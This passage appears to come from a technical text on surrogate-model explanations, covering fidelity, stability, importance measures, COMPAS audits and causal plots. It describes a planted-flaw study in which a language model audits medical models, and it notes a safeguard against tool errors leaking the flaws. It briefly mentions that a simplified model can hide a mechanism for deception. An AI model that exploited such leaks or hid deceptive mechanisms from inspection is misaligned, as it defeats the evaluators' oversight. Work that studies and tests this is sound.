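The surrogate may also fit poorly on a group that nobody thought to check. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, warn that a single global model can fit the data well in aggregate and still fail systematically in a subpopulation. To look for such regions, the analyst can fit a small tree to the errors, f − g, on half of the test rows and find the leaf with the largest average error. The other half then gives an unbiased estimate of the error in that leaf. An estimate from the first half would usually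 be too high, because the search favours regions where the errors happened to be large in that sample. The search can only use columns in the reference data, so it can't single out the German messages if no column records or indicates language.

### Fidelity holds only for the inputs tested

The surrogate tree for the small filter scored well when all eight combinations of links and sender were equally common. The table shows the same tree's scores on narrower sets of messages, again with every combination in the set equally common.

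| Test messages | R² | Mean absolute difference | Class agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations | 0.90 | 0.75 | 87.5% |
| Known senders, 0 to 3 links | 0.70 | 0.50 | 75% |
| Known senders, 0 or 1 link | −1 | 0.50 | 50% |

The last row applies to a service whose users mostly send each other messages with at most one link. For these messages, the tree blocks half and the filter blocks none. R² drops to −1, even though the mean absolute difference is smaller than in the first row, because the filter's outputs barely vary among these messages. Errors that are small relative to the full range of log-odds are large relative to this variation.

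Fidelity can fall in the same way when the inputs change after the analyst has fitted the surrogate. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) compares fidelity on training data and on real data from a shifted distribution. Fidelity fell by 21% to 23% for MUSE, a method that relies entirely on the training data, and by 13% to 19% for LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for explaining single predictions. Explanations designed to withstand such shifts lost 0% to 7%. The simplest of these, a single logistic regression and a single set of rules, had lower fidelity than the other methods, so a small fall doesn't imply high fidelity.

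A similar loss can occur at the edge of a familiar data set. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fits a linear surrogate to a neural network that predicts house prices in California. Fidelity stayed stable in the highest-income tenth of the data but fell to 0.289 in the lowest-income tenth, where the network was highly nonlinear. An analyst who reported only the statewide average would have missed this drop.

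A surrogate can match the original model on familiar inputs but differ from it on unfamiliar ones. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, by Dan Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), provides the clearest laboratory evidence. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict closing brackets in sequences such as "([]{})". They then simplified part of each network, for example by reducing the vectors that control its attention to four dimensions. On sequences with familiar bracket patterns, the simplified network's predictions matched the original's nearly 100% of the time. On unfamiliar patterns, the original still predicted almost perfectly, but the simplified version often differed from it.

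With a different simplification, the stand-in instead did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training, so an analyst studying the stand-in would have overestimated the original. The gaps also appeared in larger models that Friedman and colleagues trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages. All these simplifications altered a network's internals, whereas a global surrogate uses only its outputs. But the same problem applies to surrogates, and there is even less reason to expect a short tree to match the network on new inputs, because it keeps none of the network's internals.

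A fidelity check should score generated rows separately from real ones. A surrogate fitted only to real messages had no data on how f treats combinations that never occur, so its fidelity may be much lower on them. A pooled score would hide that difference from an operator who is worried about spammers.

Test inputs that could prove a particular explanation wrong are also useful. *Position* (2026), a paper on the science of AI training, recommends controlled shifts that preserve the supposed mechanism but break competing shortcuts. Suppose the surrogate attributes blocking to links, and messages with many links usually come from new senders. The analyst could test the surrogate on messages from known senders that contain many links.

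### Equal outputs don't prove equal reasons

When two inputs are correlated, a surrogate can use one in place of the other. Suppose the number of links, x1, and the number of exclamation marks, x2, are each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.95. The filter returns x1. If the reference data include exclamation marks but not links, the best linear surrogate is 0.95 × x2, with an R² of 0.95², or about 0.90. An operator relying on this surrogate would tell users to stop using exclamation marks, which would not change the filter's output.

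This problem is central to a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin (2018) objects in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model can match the scores by using race even if COMPAS does not. Rudin doesn't claim to know that COMPAS ignores race, only that the linear model couldn't show whether it does.

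Queries can settle it, provided that the auditor can choose the inputs:

1. Take a row from the reference data and pick one input.
2. Change that input alone, preferably to a value that occurs among similar rows.
3. Query f and g before and after the change, and record how much each output moves.
4. Repeat this for many rows and for every input of interest, including those that g doesn't use.
5. For each input, compare the changes in f with the changes in g, row by row.

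In the example, adding one unit of exclamation marks raises the surrogate's output by 0.95 but doesn't change the filter's output. The changes in the two models' outputs should be compared row by row, because opposite changes can cancel in an average, as they do in a PD curve.

When two inputs are always equal, as in the earlier example of two models that no user could tell apart, changing only one of them always creates an unrealistic row. This is a serious limit when we need to know whether the system uses a particular input at all, as in a discrimination case.

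In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how far agreement on outputs and agreement on reasons can diverge. They gave 11 language models 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage of text, and recorded the log-odds of the answer. They then removed one sentence at a time and recorded the change in log-odds. Across pairs of models, the median r² was 0.718 for the original answers, 0.451 for the changes from removing a sentence, and 0.168 for the changes from removing a single word. Noise explains little of the sentence result, because repeating the measurements gave an r² of at least 0.913.

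However, much of the agreement on answers was agreement about which questions had the answer yes. The two medians were close among questions whose correct answer was yes, at 0.498 and 0.428, and among those whose correct answer was no, at 0.407 and 0.429. Removing a sentence can also produce an unnatural prompt. In addition, nobody had trained these models to imitate each other, as an analyst trains a surrogate, so the figures are weak evidence of how a fitted tree would do. They do show that a high score on outputs can occur with a much lower score on responses.

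Chlenski and colleagues also found that a surrogate is more reliable on some inputs than on others. They used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of the passage had the most influence on GPT-4o. The predictions were right 82% of the time in the third of prompts where a single sentence supported Qwen's answer most strongly, and 47% of the time in the rest. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not indicate which predictions would be right.

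A surrogate that omits a feature the original uses is as risky as one that includes a feature the original ignores. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI systems, points out that failing to find a mechanism for deception in a simplified stand-in does not guarantee that the original has none. Similarly, the lack of a split on language in the surrogate tree is not evidence that the filter ignores language. The auditor can check by translating some messages and comparing the filter's outputs on both versions.

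### Stability

Refitting a surrogate tree on new rows may produce a different tree, even though f is the same. Decision trees are prone to this because a different split near the top changes everything below it. In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) studied how many generated rows it takes to get the same tree every time.

Their method tests each split before accepting it. Suppose that on n rows the best split beats a rival by a margin d in Gini impurity. On a new sample of n rows, the margin will be roughly normal, with mean d and variance 2σ²/n. Here σ² is the variance that a single row contributes, and the 2 is there because both samples contain error. The program accepts the split if

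d > z × √(2σ²/n)

where z is 1.28 for a 10% risk that the new sample would favour the rival. Otherwise it generates more rows. If the current risk is 30%, for which z is 0.52, the program needs about (1.28/0.52)², or six, times as many. Halving the margin between the splits quadruples the number of rows required.

Zhou and colleagues fitted a five-level tree 100 times to a random forest trained on simulated data with five inputs, using at most 10,000, 100,000 or a million generated rows per split. The trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of test cases, and raising the limit hardly changed this. But all 100 refits had the same structure only when the limit was a million rows. Measuring fidelity alone would therefore not have revealed that the smaller samples produced different explanations.

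Zhou and colleagues found something similar with an 88-question depression questionnaire answered by 836 patients. With up to 500,000 generated rows per split, one tree appeared in 86 of 100 refits. A patient answers at most five questions in this tree, and it agrees with the forest about 90% of the time. They note that a clinic could use such a tree for screening even if its structure were partly due to chance, because the clinic would then be using the tree itself to decide. A tree meant to explain the forest needs a reproducible structure.

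A tree that splits on the sender and then on links can compute the same function as one that splits in the opposite order, so the analyst shouldn't compare diagrams alone. It's better to also record which inputs the refitted trees use and where they split, then change one input and compare how several of the trees respond. If they respond alike, the differences between their diagrams don't matter.

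Generating more rows makes the surrogate choose the same split every time, even when another split is almost as good and might give a different explanation. Leo Breiman named this multiplicity the Rashomon effect. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the Rashomon set as all models whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best loss observed, and notes that two of them may explain the same prediction differently. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) distinguishes members that would become the best model after a small change to the data from those that never would. Refitting finds only the first kind, so the analyst should also look at the splits that narrowly lost.

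*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* warns that equally accurate surrogates can give conflicting explanations of the same system. Such a conflict is useful when f is fixed and the analyst can query it, because it shows what to test. If one surrogate attributes blocking to links and another to exclamation marks, the analyst can change each in turn and see which affects the filter's output. An analyst who has only a file of past outputs may have to report both explanations.

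### Rudin's objection

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should use a model they can read instead of a black box with an explanation attached. Such explanations "must be wrong", she writes, because a surrogate that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. A surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. Readers who can't tell when it is wrong can't trust the explanation or the black box, and they have two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

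Rudin also denies that black boxes are generally more accurate. When the inputs are structured and meaningful, complex and simple models often perform about equally well. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, is as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

Rudin's argument fits the small pulsar forest described earlier, because its exact tree is short enough to read and could replace the forest. The exact tree for the breast cancer forest could also replace its forest, but it is too long to be useful as an explanation.

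The owner of a system with meaningful inputs should first train a readable model on the real outcomes and see how much accuracy, if any, it loses. A surrogate can also end up replacing the model it imitates. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) trains 8,922 simple models, one for each medical code, to imitate a more complex model, and suggests that an expert may prefer a simple model to the complex one if it performs well enough.

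But many people who need an explanation can't replace the system. A regulator, an outside auditor or a company that rents a model has to find out what the existing system does, even if its owner should have built a different one. Vidal and Ferry consider after-the-fact explanations particularly important where a transparent design isn't feasible, though they accept that such explanations can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation. Rudin's evidence is also strongest for structured data. She thinks image models can be made partly interpretable without losing accuracy, but this is a weaker claim, and it doesn't show that the messaging service could filter free text with three rules.

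Query access to f also helps with part of the 10% problem. For any message, an auditor can run both models and see whether they agree. More importantly, the auditor can treat each statement in the surrogate as a hypothesis and test it on f, so that the evidence comes from f itself. Liu and Yang point out that further queries can check the claims of a query-based audit without any data on real outcomes.

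None of these checks helps a defendant or a blocked user who receives the explanation but can't query anything. Rudin's warning still applies to them, as does the proposal to call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. Any surrogate that has passed only tests of its outputs should be called that.

### What to report

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a surrogate for answering a stated range of questions, with a stated measure of error. A fidelity score can't be interpreted unless both the questions and the error measure are stated. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024) shows that a model's owner can make PD plots look harmless, so an auditor should run the queries instead of relying on finished plots.

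A report on a surrogate should state:

- which version of the black box the analyst queried, on what date and on which output scale
- where the rows for fitting and testing came from, how many there were, and which of them the analyst generated
- the type and size of the surrogate
- R² and the mean absolute difference or, for classes, the agreement within each class and the score of a constant answer
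- fidelity and average signed error for each relevant subgroup, and for the worst region found, measured on fresh rows
- fidelity on shifted inputs and on generated inputs, separately from the main score
- how f and g each respond when one input changes alone, for every input that the explanation names and for any sensitive input that it leaves out
- how many times the analyst refitted the surrogate, how often the main splits or terms came back, and which alternatives were nearly as good
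- who chose and ran the queries, and which statements about f they confirmed on f itself

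## How to find the inputs behind a behaviour, and a test with planted flaws

An operator usually begins with a behaviour that needs explaining. Suppose the messaging service learns that its filter has been blocking harmless school newsletters, and that the filter reads 40 columns describing each message. To find the columns responsible, the analyst can work in this order:

1. Screen. Change each input alone in a sample of rows, and set aside the inputs that never change the output.
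2. Rank the remaining inputs by how much the output depends on them.
3. Plot the leaders as PD or ALE curves, with their ICE curves, all on one vertical scale.
4. Look for interactions, and for groups of rows that f treats differently.
5. Confirm each claim with fresh queries, on rows that played no part in finding it.

The reference data should be the rows that show the behaviour, in this case the newsletters, because they may be so rare in the traffic that they hardly affect an average over all messages. A second run on ordinary messages gives a useful comparison, since an input that ranks high only for newsletters is a likely cause of the behaviour.

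### Screening

To screen 40 inputs, the analyst might draw 300 rows at random, query f on each unchanged row, and then query it 40 more times per row, changing a different single input each time. This takes 300 + 40 × 300 = 12,300 queries. For each input, the analyst records the average absolute change in the output, because signed changes would cancel if f responded in opposite directions in different rows.

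Each row needs a value different from its original one. Suppose 1% of messages carry a flag for a previously reported sender. If the analyst fills that column with values from randomly chosen rows, only about 2% of the rows (six of the 300) will change, so a flag with a large effect can appear to have almost none. Switching the flag in every row avoids this.

If changing an input never alters the output in the 300 rows, the analyst can be 95% confident that the same change would affect fewer than about 1% of the reference data. The analyst can then set the input aside for now, but can't conclude that f does not depend on it. A screen of this size could easily miss a flag that affects the output only in messages with two other rare features.

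### Importance as the spread of a PD curve

*A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* ranks inputs by how far their PD curves are from flat. For a numerical input, importance is the standard deviation of the curve's values over the grid:

importance(xS) = √( Σ [PD(zk) − m]² / (K − 1) )

The sum runs over the K grid values z1 to zK, and m is the mean of the curve over them. For a categorical input, importance is a quarter of the gap between the highest and lowest PD values, which roughly estimates the standard deviation.

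For example, the small filter from earlier has log-odds of −1.5 + links + 2 × links × new. Its PD curve for links takes the values −1.5, 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5, which have a standard deviation of 2.58. Its PD values for known and new senders are 0 and 3, so the rule for categories gives the sender an importance of 3/4 = 0.75. This rule gives low scores to yes-or-no inputs like this one. If half of the messages come from new senders, the standard deviation of the sender's PD values across messages is 1.5, twice what the rule gives.

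The formula for numerical inputs also counts every grid value equally, so a quantile grid is the better choice here too.

In a simulation with ten independent inputs, the true function used only five. The PD-based measure ranked those five highest for a neural network fitted to 500 rows. Two older methods that calculate importance from the network's weights each ranked an irrelevant input above a relevant one. For a model of house prices in Ames, Iowa, the PD-based measure gave the same top three inputs as the model's built-in measure, but with two of them swapped.

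The main weakness of this importance measure is that opposite effects can cancel in the PD curve, giving an importance of zero. The treatment in the depression trial described earlier would therefore rank near the bottom.

### Importance from ALE

Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, offer a pair of measures that address both cancellation and correlated inputs. Main-effect importance is the standard deviation of the ALE curve over the rows, so common values count for more than rare ones. Total-effect importance also includes interactions. The program computes it as follows:

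1. Divide the range of the input into intervals and compute each row's change in output across its own interval, exactly as for an ALE curve.
2. Keep these differences separate instead of averaging them.
3. Join one difference from each interval end to end to make a path, and repeat until every difference belongs to a path.
4. Shift the paths so that they all pass through zero at the same central point, and take the standard deviation over all paths and rows.

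Suppose f = x1x2, where x1 varies evenly from −1 to 1 and x2 is −1 in half of the rows and 1 in the other half. Within each interval, half of the differences are negative and half positive, so the ALE curve is flat and the main-effect importance of x1 is zero. If the program instead joins differences of the same sign across intervals, half of the paths fall with a slope of −1 and half rise with a slope of 1. The standard deviation of the values along these paths is 0.58, so x1 no longer looks irrelevant.

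The result depends on which differences the program joins. The simplest rule joins the smallest difference from each interval, then the second smallest from each, and so on. With a jagged model such as a random forest, this makes noise look like importance. In one simulation with a random forest, this rule gave a total importance of 0.213 to an input that had no part in the true function. Zhu and Apley's other rule reduced the figure to 0.041 by joining rows that have similar values for the inputs that interact most with the one under study.

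They prove that, without sampling error, total importance is never lower than main-effect importance, and the two are equal only if f is additive in the input. A large gap therefore points to an interaction. The table shows both measures for a neural network that predicts the logarithm of hourly bicycle rentals from ten inputs, with each input's rank in brackets.

| Input | Main-effect importance | Total importance |
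|---|---|---|
| Hour of the day | 1.233 (1st) | 1.983 (1st) |
| Feeling temperature | 0.262 (2nd) | 0.363 (3rd) |
| Quarter | 0.261 (3rd) | 0.287 (4th) |
| Month | 0.109 (4th) | 0.223 (joint 6th) |
| Working day | 0.090 (5th) | 0.561 (2nd) |
| Holiday | 0.025 (10th) | 0.268 (5th) |

The working-day input interacts most strongly with the hour. Predicted rentals peak at the morning and evening rush hours on working days but not on other days. These differences largely cancel when averaged over all 24 hours, so an analyst who used only the main effects might never have plotted the working-day input.

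Zhu and Apley also fitted three equally accurate types of model to 10,000 simulated rows in which two of the four inputs were strongly correlated. The ALE measures ranked the inputs consistently across the three models, while measures based on shuffling an input or on Shapley values did not. Zhu and Apley consider this consistency an advantage of ALE, though an auditor may want to know whether the models respond differently to unusual inputs. On their laptop, the ALE measures took at most about three seconds per input, compared with 12 to 40 minutes for Shapley values.

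ALE importance has the same trouble with near-duplicate inputs as ALE curves do, so the analyst should still treat such inputs as one.

### Interactions and subgroups

If the gap between an input's total and main-effect importance shows that it interacts with something, the analyst next has to identify the other input. The H statistic is one option. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* proposes another, which computes the importance of x1 at each value of x2, takes the standard deviation of the results, repeats this with the inputs reversed, and averages the two standard deviations. In a test on a boosted tree model, this measure ranked the only true interaction first, whereas H gave its highest values to two pairs of irrelevant inputs, probably because of the weakness in its denominator described earlier.

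However, the alternative can miss an interaction completely. If f = x1x2 and each input is either −1 or 1, x1 has the same importance at either value of x2, so the measure is zero even though f is purely an interaction. H is 1 in this case, so it makes sense to compute both.

To look for groups that f treats differently, the analyst can adapt a search from Liu and Yang, who wrote an audit script that uses only queries:

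1. Query f on the reference data and fit an additive model to its log-odds.
2. List candidate groups that meet one to three conditions, such as "new sender and at least three links", and contain 2% to 50% of the rows.
3. Add a yes-or-no column for membership of a candidate group to the additive model and refit it. The column's coefficient is the group's departure from what the other inputs imply.
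4. Keep the strongest candidate in the model, search again, and report groups with a departure of at least 0.5.

Each group's average error under the additive model understates the departure. Suppose f subtracts 1 from the log-odds of German messages from new senders, and the four combinations of language and sender are equally common. The additive model absorbs much of this by lowering its estimates for all German messages and all new senders, so the group's average error is only −0.25. The coefficient of the membership column is −1, the correct value. Liu and Yang initially used the average error but changed the measure for this reason before their main test.

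### Confirming a claim

The analyst should turn each finding into a numerical prediction that a query could prove wrong. For the small filter, one prediction is that an extra link adds 3 to the log-odds of any message from a new sender. To test this, the analyst draws new rows, adds one link to each, and reports the average change in log-odds and the share of rows that moved as predicted. The rows have to be new because a search tends to overstate the effects it picks out.

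As a last check, the analyst takes 100 newsletters that the filter blocked, sets the suspected input to an ordinary value in each, and counts how many the filter now allows. If it allows 80, the input explains most of the problem. If it allows only ten, the input may have a real effect, but something else is blocking most of them.

### Distill-and-compare

An auditor who can't query the black box has no way to confirm a claim like this. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, devised a method for auditors who have only a file of past cases, with the black box's score and the real outcome for each:

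1. Fit a readable model to the scores. This is the mimic model.
2. Fit another model of the same type to the real outcomes, using the same rows and inputs. This is the outcome model.
3. Subtract one model's curve for each input from the other's, and look at where they differ.

Where the mimic's curve is higher, the black box appears to assign more risk than the outcomes justify. The method needs models whose parts can be subtracted, so Tan and colleagues used additive models, with interactions for some pairs of inputs. They point out that comparing two decision trees this way isn't straightforward. If the scores aren't linear in the log-odds of the outcome, the auditor first rescales them so that they are. The auditor also refits both models on many random splits of the data to get confidence intervals, which help separate real differences from noise.

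Tan and colleagues first tried the method on systems they knew something about. One was a simple published score that adds 3, 1 and 1 points for three circumstances to estimate whether a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon. The mimic recovered these values and gave zero to every other input. Another was a Chicago police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. The mimic assigned importance to the eight inputs the police said they used, and none to eight they said they didn't use, including race and sex. The outcome model did use the unused inputs, which shows that the mimic was reproducing the score and not simply the outcomes.

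Their main audit was of COMPAS, the recidivism score at the centre of the dispute between ProPublica and Rudin. They used ProPublica's records of fewer than 7,000 people from Broward County. The mimic and outcome models agreed closely on the effects of prior offences and of age between 20 and 70. At ages 18 and 19, the mimic predicted low risk, while the outcome model predicted the highest risk for the youngest people. The mimic also assigned more risk to African Americans and women than the outcomes warranted, and less to white people and men.

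These results are weak evidence about what COMPAS uses, because the mimic model copied it poorly. Its typical error was about 2 points on a ten-point scale, and a random forest did no better. Adding 3,000 more scored cases barely reduced the error, so a shortage of data was probably not the main cause.

Tan and colleagues suspected that the file lacked important inputs and devised a test for this. If the black box uses an input that is missing from the file and also predicts the outcome, the mimic and outcome models should tend to make large errors on the same people. The correlation between the two sets of errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three systems they audited. Two additive models could also share errors because neither can represent some complicated pattern, but the random forest fit equally poorly, which makes that less likely here.

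The finding on race is therefore open to Rudin's objection that race may be standing in for something the auditor can't see. Tan and colleagues included race to find out whether the scores differ by race after accounting for the other recorded inputs. Such a difference deserves attention even if COMPAS doesn't use race as an input. Tan and colleagues also warn that the outcomes may reflect historical discrimination, so a score that agrees with the outcome model isn't necessarily fair.

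### A test with planted flaws

A real audit has no list of the model's errors to check the findings against. In a November 2026 preprint, Liu and Yang created such a list by planting known errors in medical models, then asked a large language model to find them.

The data came from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. Liu and Yang trained four types of model on the earlier patients: a logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees, a neural network, and an explainable boosting machine, which is an additive model with a few pairwise interactions. Each type predicted two outcomes six months after the stroke, death and "death or dependency", from 25 clinical inputs. This gave eight clean models. They then made three flawed copies of each, with one flaw per copy:

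- a subgroup whose risk the model underestimates, made by subtracting 1 from the log-odds of patients who met two or three conditions, such as being female with a loss of half the visual field
- a reversed risk factor, so that, for example, the predicted risk of death fell with age
- an implausible step, made by adding or subtracting 1 above an arbitrary cut point in age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke

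The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could write and run code that sent inputs to a model and received log-odds, but it had no access to the models' weights or to patient records. It audited each of the 32 models three times, in separate sessions. Each time it had to return a surrogate, a list of problems and a list of medically unexpected relationships. The prompt didn't mention planted flaws. Liu and Yang fixed the rules for judging the replies before the first run, and a program applied them.

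Before the first run, they also found that error messages from the query tool exposed the layer of code that added the flaw, and they fixed the messages so that GPT-6 Astra couldn't see the flaws by accident. None of the tool calls in the 96 audits that followed was an attempt to look inside the tool or the model.

#### The surrogates

GPT-6 Astra's surrogates had a mean R² of 0.976 on later patients and a mean absolute difference in log-odds of 0.126, compared with 0.959 and 0.186 for an additive surrogate that an analyst fitted. The neural networks were the hardest to imitate, with a mean R² of 0.941. When GPT-6 Astra also received the weights of the two clean networks, its R² for them rose only from 0.947 to 0.951.

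The comparison with the analyst is uneven because GPT-6 Astra's surrogates had a median of 128 terms and the analyst's had 42. Liu and Yang accept that a clinician couldn't understand a description that long at a glance. It is doubtful whether a surrogate with 128 terms, about 25 of them products of two inputs, still counts as readable, but it does give an auditor many precise statements to test.

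#### Finding the flaws

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. It found every planted subgroup and step. All three failures were on the same model, a logistic regression in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder. That effect averaged 0.29 in the clean model, the smallest of the effects they reversed. The others averaged 0.44 to 1.75. The three runs on each model always agreed, so there were effectively 24 independent tests rather than 72, and the 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%.

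The audit script found all 24 flaws. It was written to search for those kinds of flaw and included a list of established risk factors, whereas GPT-6 Astra had to supply that medical knowledge itself. But GPT-6 Astra's prompt also named the three kinds of problem to look for: subgroups, wrong directions and steps. An operator who already knows what kind of flaw to look for may do just as well with a short script, which costs less and gives the same answer every time. The study doesn't show how well GPT-6 Astra would find a kind of flaw that its prompt didn't name.

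#### Why most of the reported problems failed the check

Liu and Yang had planted 24 problems, and GPT-6 Astra reported 1,132. The program could check 1,089 of the reported problems on the models, and 655 of those (60%) failed the check. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail.

The check measured average behaviour. To pass, a step had to change the PD curve by at least 0.25 at the reported cut point, and a subgroup had to differ by at least 0.25 from what the patients' other inputs implied. But most of the reports described a small jump at one cut point, or the predictions for one profile of patient. Boosted trees and explainable boosting machines contain many small jumps by construction, and GPT-6 Astra listed about 20 problems per run for them, compared with 1.5 for logistic regressions.

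Liu and Yang sorted the failures into three groups after seeing the results. In the table, "too small" means that the model showed the effect in the reported direction and at least half the reported size, but the effect was smaller than 0.25. "Some patients" means that the report was true for at least 5% of the training patients.

| Reported problem | Checkable | Passed | Too small | Some patients | Not found |
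|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Wrong direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

Most of the failures were therefore real but minor steps. Only 15% of the checkable reports described something the program couldn't find in the models at all. The share was 9% for steps, a third for subgroups, and 55% for reports that a risk factor worked in the wrong direction. Wrong-direction reports were the least reliable, though they are the most likely to alarm a clinician.

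An operator can't tell from the top item on the list alone whether a model has a serious flaw. When GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw, it listed that flaw first in 68 of 69 runs. But 21 of the 24 runs on clean models also listed at least one problem, and the first item passed the check in only six of those 21 runs. Liu and Yang recommend that a program check every reported problem on the model before a person reads the list, which is the confirmation step described above.

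#### Unexpected relationships

GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 different relationships in the clean models that weren't among the established risk factors. Liu and Yang tested each on patients who joined the trial later. They counted a relationship as holding if a regression on all 25 inputs gave the stated direction with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

Only 68 relationships held, or 11%, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. A conventional regression scan of the training data did better, at 28%, though its list was shorter and included only its strongest candidates. When Liu and Yang kept only the relationships that also passed the same test on the training data, the rates were 33% for GPT-6 Astra and 30% for the scan, too close to tell apart. Nearly all the relationships kept from GPT-6 Astra's list were also on the scan's list. A real but weak relationship can fail such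 a test by chance, so 11% isn't exactly the share that were true, but it is too low to treat the list as medical knowledge.

The study has other limits. It covers one language model and one well-known public data set, whose published results GPT-6 Astra may have learned in training. The planted flaws were artificial and mostly large. The plan was in a private repository instead of a public registry, and Liu and Yang chose the thresholds for sorting failed reports after seeing the data. All 32 models had named clinical inputs, which let GPT-6 Astra identify medically implausible effects.

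### When a PD curve can be read causally

An accurate description of a model can include patterns that don't exist in the world. For example, one of the flawed stroke models adds 1 to the log-odds of death or dependency for every patient over 69. An auditor who reports this jump is right about the model, even though no patient's actual risk jumps at that age.

Errors like this also arise without anyone planting them. Zhu and Apley repeat a well-known example about scurvy in sailors. A model that predicts scurvy from citrus consumption alone would correctly show that its predictions fall as consumption rises. But boiled citrus juice did not protect sailors, because boiling degrades vitamin C, which is not one of the model's inputs.

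There is a condition under which a PD curve does show a causal effect in the world. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, attribute it to Zhao and Hastie. The other inputs, xC, must satisfy the back-door criterion, which has two parts:

- xC contains nothing that xS affects.
- xC blocks every path between xS and the outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into xS, such as a path through a common cause of both.

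*Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning* uses the example of a patient's age, which can affect both the choice of treatment and its result. If age is the only common cause, a model's PD curve for treatment can show a causal effect only if the model includes age.

The condition works because of how causal inference adjusts for common causes. The average outcome if everyone had xS = x is

Σ E[Y | xS = x, xC = c] × P(xC = c)

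where Y is the outcome and the sum runs over the possible values c of the other inputs. If f(x, c) equals the expected outcome for those inputs, this is exactly the definition of partial dependence. So f must also be accurate, including at combinations of x and c that rarely occur together, where correlated inputs cause the most trouble. The analyst can't verify the back-door criterion from f, or usually from the data alone, because it depends on which variables cause which. *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions* discusses causal PD and ALE plots for networks in which the causal arrows are already known.

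A PD curve often fails the first part of the criterion because the model includes another variable that the input affects. Loftus and colleagues give an invented example in which parents' income P affects a school's funding F, and both affect graduates' starting salary S. Apart from random noise, F = 2P³ and S = F − P². If a model has learned the salary equation perfectly, then f = F − P². When P rises from 0.5 to 1, the PD curve falls by 0.75, because the calculation leaves F unchanged. In the example, however, F also rises, from 0.25 to 2 on average, so the average salary rises by 1. The PD curve describes f correctly, but a reader who used it to predict how raising P would change salaries would get the direction wrong.

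To show the full effect on the model's output, Loftus and colleagues propose causal dependence plots. The analyst supplies a causal model of the inputs, which doesn't need to include the outcome, and proceeds as follows:

1. Set P to a chosen value in a row.
2. Use the causal model to update every input that P affects, keeping the row's own random deviations.
3. Query f on the updated row.
4. Average over the rows and repeat for other values of P.

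For the salary model, this curve rises by 1, as it should. Skipping the second step gives the ordinary PD curve. Loftus and colleagues prove that PD shows the natural direct effect of an input on the model's output, which is the part of the effect that doesn't pass through other inputs.

Neither plot corrects for a model that has learned the wrong function. When Loftus and colleagues trained a random forest on data from the salary example, its PD curve for parental income rose, although the true direct effect is negative. Parental income and funding are closely related in these data, so the forest probably learned some of funding's effect as an effect of income.

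The causal model can also be wrong. If income doesn't affect funding, the full effect equals the direct effect, and raising P from 0.5 to 1 lowers the predicted salary by 0.75 instead of raising it by 1. Loftus and colleagues suggest drawing the curves for every plausible causal model and showing the range between them. Here the range includes both a rise and a fall, so an analyst who can't choose between the two causal models can't tell whether higher income would raise or lower the prediction.

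## What goes wrong when the inputs are embedding coordinates

The stroke models in the planted-flaw test had named clinical inputs, which helped the auditor recognise implausible effects. An analyst of the full messaging filter has no named inputs if f starts from the embedding. Both methods still run on the 768 coordinates, and a PD curve for one coordinate correctly describes the classifier. But the curve also depends on which axes the encoder uses, and the encoder could use different axes without changing any of the filter's outputs.

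### The rotation example

Suppose the embedding has two coordinates, e1 and e2. The filter uses e1 as its score and blocks a message when the score is above 0. The PD curve for e1 has a slope of 1, and the curve for e2 is flat. A tree with one split, at e1 = 0, reproduces every decision.

An engineer now turns the axes by 45 degrees, which gives the new coordinates

u1 = (e1 − e2)/√2 and u2 = (e1 + e2)/√2

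The engineer builds this change into the encoder's last layer and adjusts the classifier's weights to match, so the score becomes 0.71 × u1 + 0.71 × u2. A message with e1 = 2 and e2 = 1 now has the coordinates 0.71 and 2.12, and its score is still 2. Every other message also keeps its score, so nobody who sees only messages and decisions could tell that anything had changed, but the explanations change considerably.

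| | Original axes | After the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Score of any message | e1 | the same |
| Slopes of the two PD curves | 1 and 0 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| More important coordinate | e1 | neither |
| Agreement of the best one-split tree | 100% | 75% |
| Leaves needed for 99% agreement | 2 | about 50 |
| R² of a linear surrogate | 1 | 1 |
| Non-zero weights in that surrogate | 1 | 2 |

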